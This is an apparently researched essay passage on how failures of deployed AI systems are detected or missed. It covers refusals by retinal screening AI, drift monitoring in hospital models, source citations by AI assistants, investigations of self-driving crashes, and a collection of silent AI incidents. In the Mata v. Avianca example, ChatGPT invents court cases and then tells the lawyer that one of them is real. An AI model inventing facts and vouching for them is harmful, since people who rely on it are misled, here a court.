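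Brant and colleagues explain that Google chose this trade-off, setting the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and that a clinic could in principle lower the threshold. On photographs it accepted, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and graded the other four as moderate, which still led to a referral. The figures imply that it refused about 13 of the 146 severe cases. Those patients were also referred, because the programme refers everyone with an unreadable eye. Every severe case in the sample therefore led to a referral, partly because of the refusals.

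The published figures don't include a test of whether the system refuses the right photographs. For such a test, someone would have to make it grade the refused ones too and count the errors. If it correctly graded most of the 351 that specialists could read, a lower threshold would spare many patients a trip at little risk.

Refusal rates elsewhere vary widely. A review of screening programmes, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable, and that in one further study the AI refused 36% and an ophthalmologist 16%. Some programmes don't report the rate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients in a later Thai trial of Google's system. Their paper, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, gives a single figure of 31.5% that combines referrals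 for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable photographs.

A low refusal rate is not necessarily better. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a different system examined 686 eyes at an Indian health centre and refused only four. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The system gave a result for 46 of those 50, including all 21 with cataracts, and patients were not told that experts could not read the photographs. Nurses would probably prefer this system to Google's because it almost never sends anyone away, but abstention should prevent results based on unreadable photographs.

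### What happens to the refused patients

A refusal protects a patient only if someone else then examines the eye. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (2026) studied a programme in the United States that photographs patients' eyes during other appointments. Of 3,121 examinations that called for a visit to an eye specialist, only 32.3% led to a completed visit within six months. These were referrals for any reason, not refusals by an AI, and patients told only that their photograph was unclear might be even less likely to go.

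The effect on a programme can be large. Suppose 100 patients have the disease. The system refuses the photographs of 20 and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80, so its developers can report a sensitivity of 95%. The programme identifies about 83 of the 100 if a third of the refused patients see a specialist, and 76 if none do.

Published accuracy figures often leave out ungradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, cites an earlier count of about 31 studies that dropped these images before calculating their results. The studies in the review itself lacked data on ungradable images, so the reviewers could not tell how many patients the programmes had lost. The review did find that patients were more likely to attend a follow-up appointment when an AI had graded their photographs, possibly because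 an immediate result is more persuasive than a letter weeks later.

### Noticing that a system is getting worse

A hospital also wants to know when a system's error rate rises, even if it can't tell which patients are affected, and refusals can help with this. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports the yearly share of examinations that one screening programme's AI judged unreadable. The share rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021 and fell to 7% in 2023, while the share with possible disease stayed between 11.6% and 17.2% throughout. The photographs or the way staff took them had evidently changed, rather than the patients' diabetes, and the programme could see this without any confirmed diagnoses.

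Engineers in factories have long used control charts to separate such changes from ordinary variation. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues at the FDA adapted the method to medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). A cumulative sum chart adds up small daily excesses until they cross a limit. Suppose a system for chest X-rays normally receives fewer than one wrong image a day, such as an X-ray of a knee. The chart adds any excess over 1.5 wrong images a day to a running total and sounds an alarm when the total passes 4. If four wrong images a day start to arrive, the total is 2.5 after one day and 5 after two, so the alarm sounds on the second day, although neither day's excess would have set it off alone.

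In a simulation with 100 images a day, Zamzmi and colleagues' charts detected within two days that the share of wrong images had risen from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. This change was easy to detect because the wrong images were not chest X-rays. A new disease on a real chest X-ray is harder to detect, and COVID-19 provided a natural test of this. In 2024 Ali Kore and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that tracking a chest X-ray model's performance was a poor way to notice the change in its inputs when the pandemic arrived. Methods that compared incoming data with older data could detect the change, but their success depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they came from. A hospital can therefore miss a major change in its patients if it tracks only accuracy, and may get an alarm about a change that hasn't worsened its model's performance if it tracks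 only inputs.

### Missing inputs and late data

The longest follow-up of ordinary hospital systems points to more mundane signals. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The systems predicted deterioration on the ward (A), sepsis (B), a diagnosis in outpatient clinics (C) and a bad outcome after a CT or MRI scan (D). Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time.

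Kopanitsa tracked how well each system ranked patients by risk (the AUROC) and whether its stated risks were too extreme (the *calibration slope*). The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the system overstates high risks and understates low ones.

| System | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
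| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the ranking barely changed in the first six months, while the stated risks were already drifting. By the later period, system A also overestimated risk on average. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and the average error together, a stated risk of 80% meant a true risk of about 65%. The ward team uses these risks to decide which patients need urgent attention, so such an error matters even if the ranking is good. System D fits the pattern less well because its ranking got clearly worse and its slope changed least in the first six months.

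Calibration can only be measured once outcomes are known, which took one to three days for system A but two to eight weeks for system C. Kopanitsa therefore looked for signals available at the moment of prediction. The most consistent was the share of missing inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not yet come back. Data delays and changes in which inputs were available also accompanied worse calibration in most of the systems. These signals changed before or as the calibration slope fell.

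Patients' demographics mattered little. On a standardized scale where 0 means no association, they scored between −0.06 and −0.03 across the four systems, while missing inputs scored between −0.42 and −0.21. Two systems recorded how often staff acknowledged or overrode the alerts. These rates might be expected to reflect staff's experience of errors, but they showed no clear association either.

This mechanism is plausible. A system trained on complete records can't detect that a blood test is merely late, so it calculates a risk from whatever data it has. Missing data are also easy to count, and a hospital can often fix the cause without changing the model. But the evidence is weaker than the consistent results suggest. Any two quantities that drift steadily over two years will correlate, and each system supplied only about two dozen monthly values. Kopanitsa's combined model includes a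 term for time, which reduces the problem of shared drift but may not remove it. The study also didn't set an alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many weeks of warning or how many false alarms a hospital would get.

Kopanitsa points out that a warning can change the outcome that a hospital later uses to judge the warning. Suppose system A gives ten patients an 80% risk of needing intensive care. The ward team treats them early, and only five need intensive care. The system now looks overconfident, although it may have been right about what would have happened without early treatment. Systems A and B did increasingly overestimate risk after they came into use, and some of this apparent decline could be due to staff acting successfully on their warnings. Signals such as missing inputs don't have this problem, because they exist before anyone treats the patient.

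### Sources cited by AI assistants

Outside medicine, the signal most people encounter is a link. AI assistants that search the web usually cite pages beside their statements, and a reader can check a statement against the cited page without access to the model.

Links are a useful signal only if answers with missing or irrelevant links are more often wrong, and in 2025 links were unreliable. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to judge about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious problems with the sources in 31% of the answers and major problems with accuracy in 20%. The 31% includes answers with missing sources, so it overstates how often a cited page fails to support the claim beside it. All four companies have since replaced their models, so the current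 rates could be quite different.

A bad link can still help a careful reader by showing that the statement has no support. The journalists in this audit knew the subject and opened the pages because that was their task. Ordinary users may not know the subject or open the pages, and almost nobody in Zheng and colleagues' pilot noticed when a linked source contradicted the answer.

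## Accident and incident reports

Follow-up studies can count a system's errors because someone checks every output in a sample. Accident investigators start from one failure and work backwards through sensor logs, video and software records. They can show, second by second, what the system registered, whether it warned anyone and what other evidence would have revealed the error. The most detailed investigations concern self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance.

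### A label that kept changing

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

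| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None calculated |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
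| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car starts to slow and an alert sounds |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

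The changing label was a warning that no alarm used. Some of the labels had to be wrong, as when a language model gives conflicting answers to a repeated question. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. At the speed it was travelling, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car in about 28 metres, so an alarm based on the earlier label changes could have left enough room. Whether Uber could have used such an alarm on ordinary roads depends on how often labels also changed for harmless objects, which can't be determined from a single crash.

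Because of false alarms, the software was designed to hold back hard braking for one second after identifying an emergency, so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time, and the operator heard no alert until the delay was over. She had been looking at her phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash.

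The car also had automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber's set-up disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations are good evidence about this crash, although Volvo ran them itself. They do not show how often the two systems would miss the same pedestrian.

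### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software registered a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the car moved when it should have stayed where it was.

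The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, published more detail in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had misjudged the pedestrian's position, which led to the wrong classification. A side camera still showed her feet and legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person or track them. The first effective warning came from a measurement of the wheels. One wheel was spinning against her leg, and the car finally stopped because the software registered the abnormal motion.

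A simpler check might have worked earlier. The car had been tracking a person close in front of it before the collision and could not locate her afterwards. A rule that keeps the car still after any such disappearance would not require the software to recognise a body under the car. Exponent also compared the car with a human driver, concluding that an attentive one would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor bump, but that is much less serious than the injury it could prevent.

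Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. An investigator who relied on that report would have misunderstood the accident. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise also lost its state permits for driverless testing and deployment.

### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

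Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, which Chakraborty (2026) describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility, or the driver got no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's records showed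 more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

NHTSA describes these findings as concerns and has not yet concluded that the system is defective. Glare often leaves a washed-out area in the image, so a better monitor could probably detect the glare with the same camera. But if the glare hides a car completely, no analysis of that image can recover the car, and the system needs either another sensor or a driver who takes over in time. Radar could have provided a second view. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title alone doesn't establish what the document concluded.

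Tesla began developing an improved monitor on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the effect of glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the improved monitor or which cars had it.

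Detecting a failure helps only if the driver notices the alert. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, refers to a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asked about updates meant to reduce false detections and needless braking. Tesla may have made the alert less noticeable because it was going off too often, much as Uber delayed its emergency braking, but the letter does not establish this.

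According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. The agency also asked Tesla about 15 public messages. In one, Elon Musk answered a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this could reasonably take a missing alert to mean that the cameras have a clear view. In August 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight of the letter's 24 requests.

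### Driverless cars in closed work zones

Waymo's driverless taxis failed repeatedly in construction zones, so there was a chance to learn from the first failures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event in Phoenix on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway work zones. A company safety committee began to review these events on April 20. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in total in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

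Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On June 16, Waymo began installing software that avoids closed work zones and detects when the car is already inside one, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

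On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed. Waymo said there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt.

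Waymo's cars can ask remote employees for advice, but Potter's account mentions no such request in either November incident. A request would have been unlikely if the software had missed the closure, because nothing would have triggered it. Quartz (2026) gives two causes for the incidents behind the recall: some cars failed to detect the closure signs, and others gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, the software may have registered the closure and still driven in. Sending every conflict between a detected closure sign and the planned route to a remote employee could help in that case, but not when the car fails to detect the sign.

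Another Waymo recall shows a similar difference. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2026), the software may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software had detected a hazard, so the failure was probably in how it responded.

When a car doesn't detect a sign, the information has to come from outside the car. The Phoenix work zones were planned in advance, so an accurate schedule from the road authority could have kept the cars away without any sign recognition. A person who notices that one car has entered a closure can also block that ramp for the rest of the fleet. This doesn't stop the first car and works only if someone notices quickly, but it might have kept out some of the later cars in Phoenix or on Route 101.

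### Incidents that no monitor flagged

These investigations cover a handful of cases. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to measure how common silent failures are by collecting 50 incidents involving AI systems. Of these, 36 came from public records such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. The other 14 were composites built from anonymised patterns, and Bajaj excluded them from the main figure. An incident counts as silent if no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. By this definition 19 of the 36 real incidents (53%) were silent:

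| Type of failure | Real incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration, such as outdated documents in a search index | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the measuring system is itself at fault | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change to the model | 4 | 2 |

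Evaluation failures are silent by definition because they occur in the system that should raise the alert. Excluding them, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent. The paper's abstract describes operational failures as silent by definition, but the body applies this description to evaluation failures, and none of the 36 real incidents is operational. The classification can also be uncertain. The paper counts one borderline case, a Waymo error related to lighting, as an evaluation failure because the named cause was a gap in the test data.

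Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents into types and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but this did not test the judgment that no alert had gone off. That judgment is often harder to make, because a court ruling on invented citations, for example, is unlikely to describe a company's monitoring. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, whose faulty records led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, although Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI.

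A silent failure may still be detectable. Bajaj calls a failure *structural* if no function of the available signals could reveal it, and *incidental* if a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. Most of the integration, drift and evaluation failures were incidental. This finding is more useful than the 53% figure because it suggests that many of these systems lacked a known check.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of Bajaj's leading examples, a lawyer filed a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. No software raised an alert, so detection depended on an outsider checking the cases. The airline's lawyers searched a legal database and told the court that they could not find them. The lawyers who had filed the brief still stood by the cases for weeks.

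### Failures that leave no report

Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm, and this affects how many of them are silent. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times and its monitor flags 900 of those failures. People usually act on the flags, so harm follows in only 5% of flagged failures, compared with 50% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 |
| Failures that cause harm | 45 | 50 |

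In this made-up example, the monitor catches 90% of failures, yet 53% of the 95 harmful incidents are silent, the same share as in Bajaj's collection. Bajaj argues that a bias toward dramatic incidents does not explain the result, since none of the infrastructure failures was silent. But that comparison only shows that types of failure differ, and the collection still lacks the failures that a warning stopped before they did harm.

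Selection can also work in the other direction. If a model gives a slightly wrong answer and nobody checks it, the failure stays silent and never enters a collection. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 53% could be too high or too low as an estimate for all failures. Bajaj suspects that evaluation failures in particular are underreported, because people rarely trace harm back to a faulty measurement.

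Driving reports are also incomplete. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance, but in October 2025 NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) told Tesla that numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from consistently identifying all relevant FSD crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to underreporting. The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in glare, fog and dust, but because of these reporting gaps, dividing nine by the 3.2 million cars would give a meaningless failure rate.

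A system can also perform badly in one situation and well overall. Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure could be right despite the work-zone incidents, but it wouldn't show that the cars recognise closed ramps.

To find out how often a warning works, investigators need records of ordinary drives as well as crashes. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with and without FSD, and for counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the monitor. If those counts come from selected test footage, they will not give the rates on real roads. To measure those rates, someone would have to take a random sample of drives, including uneventful ones, and check from the video or a second sensor whether the cameras could see.
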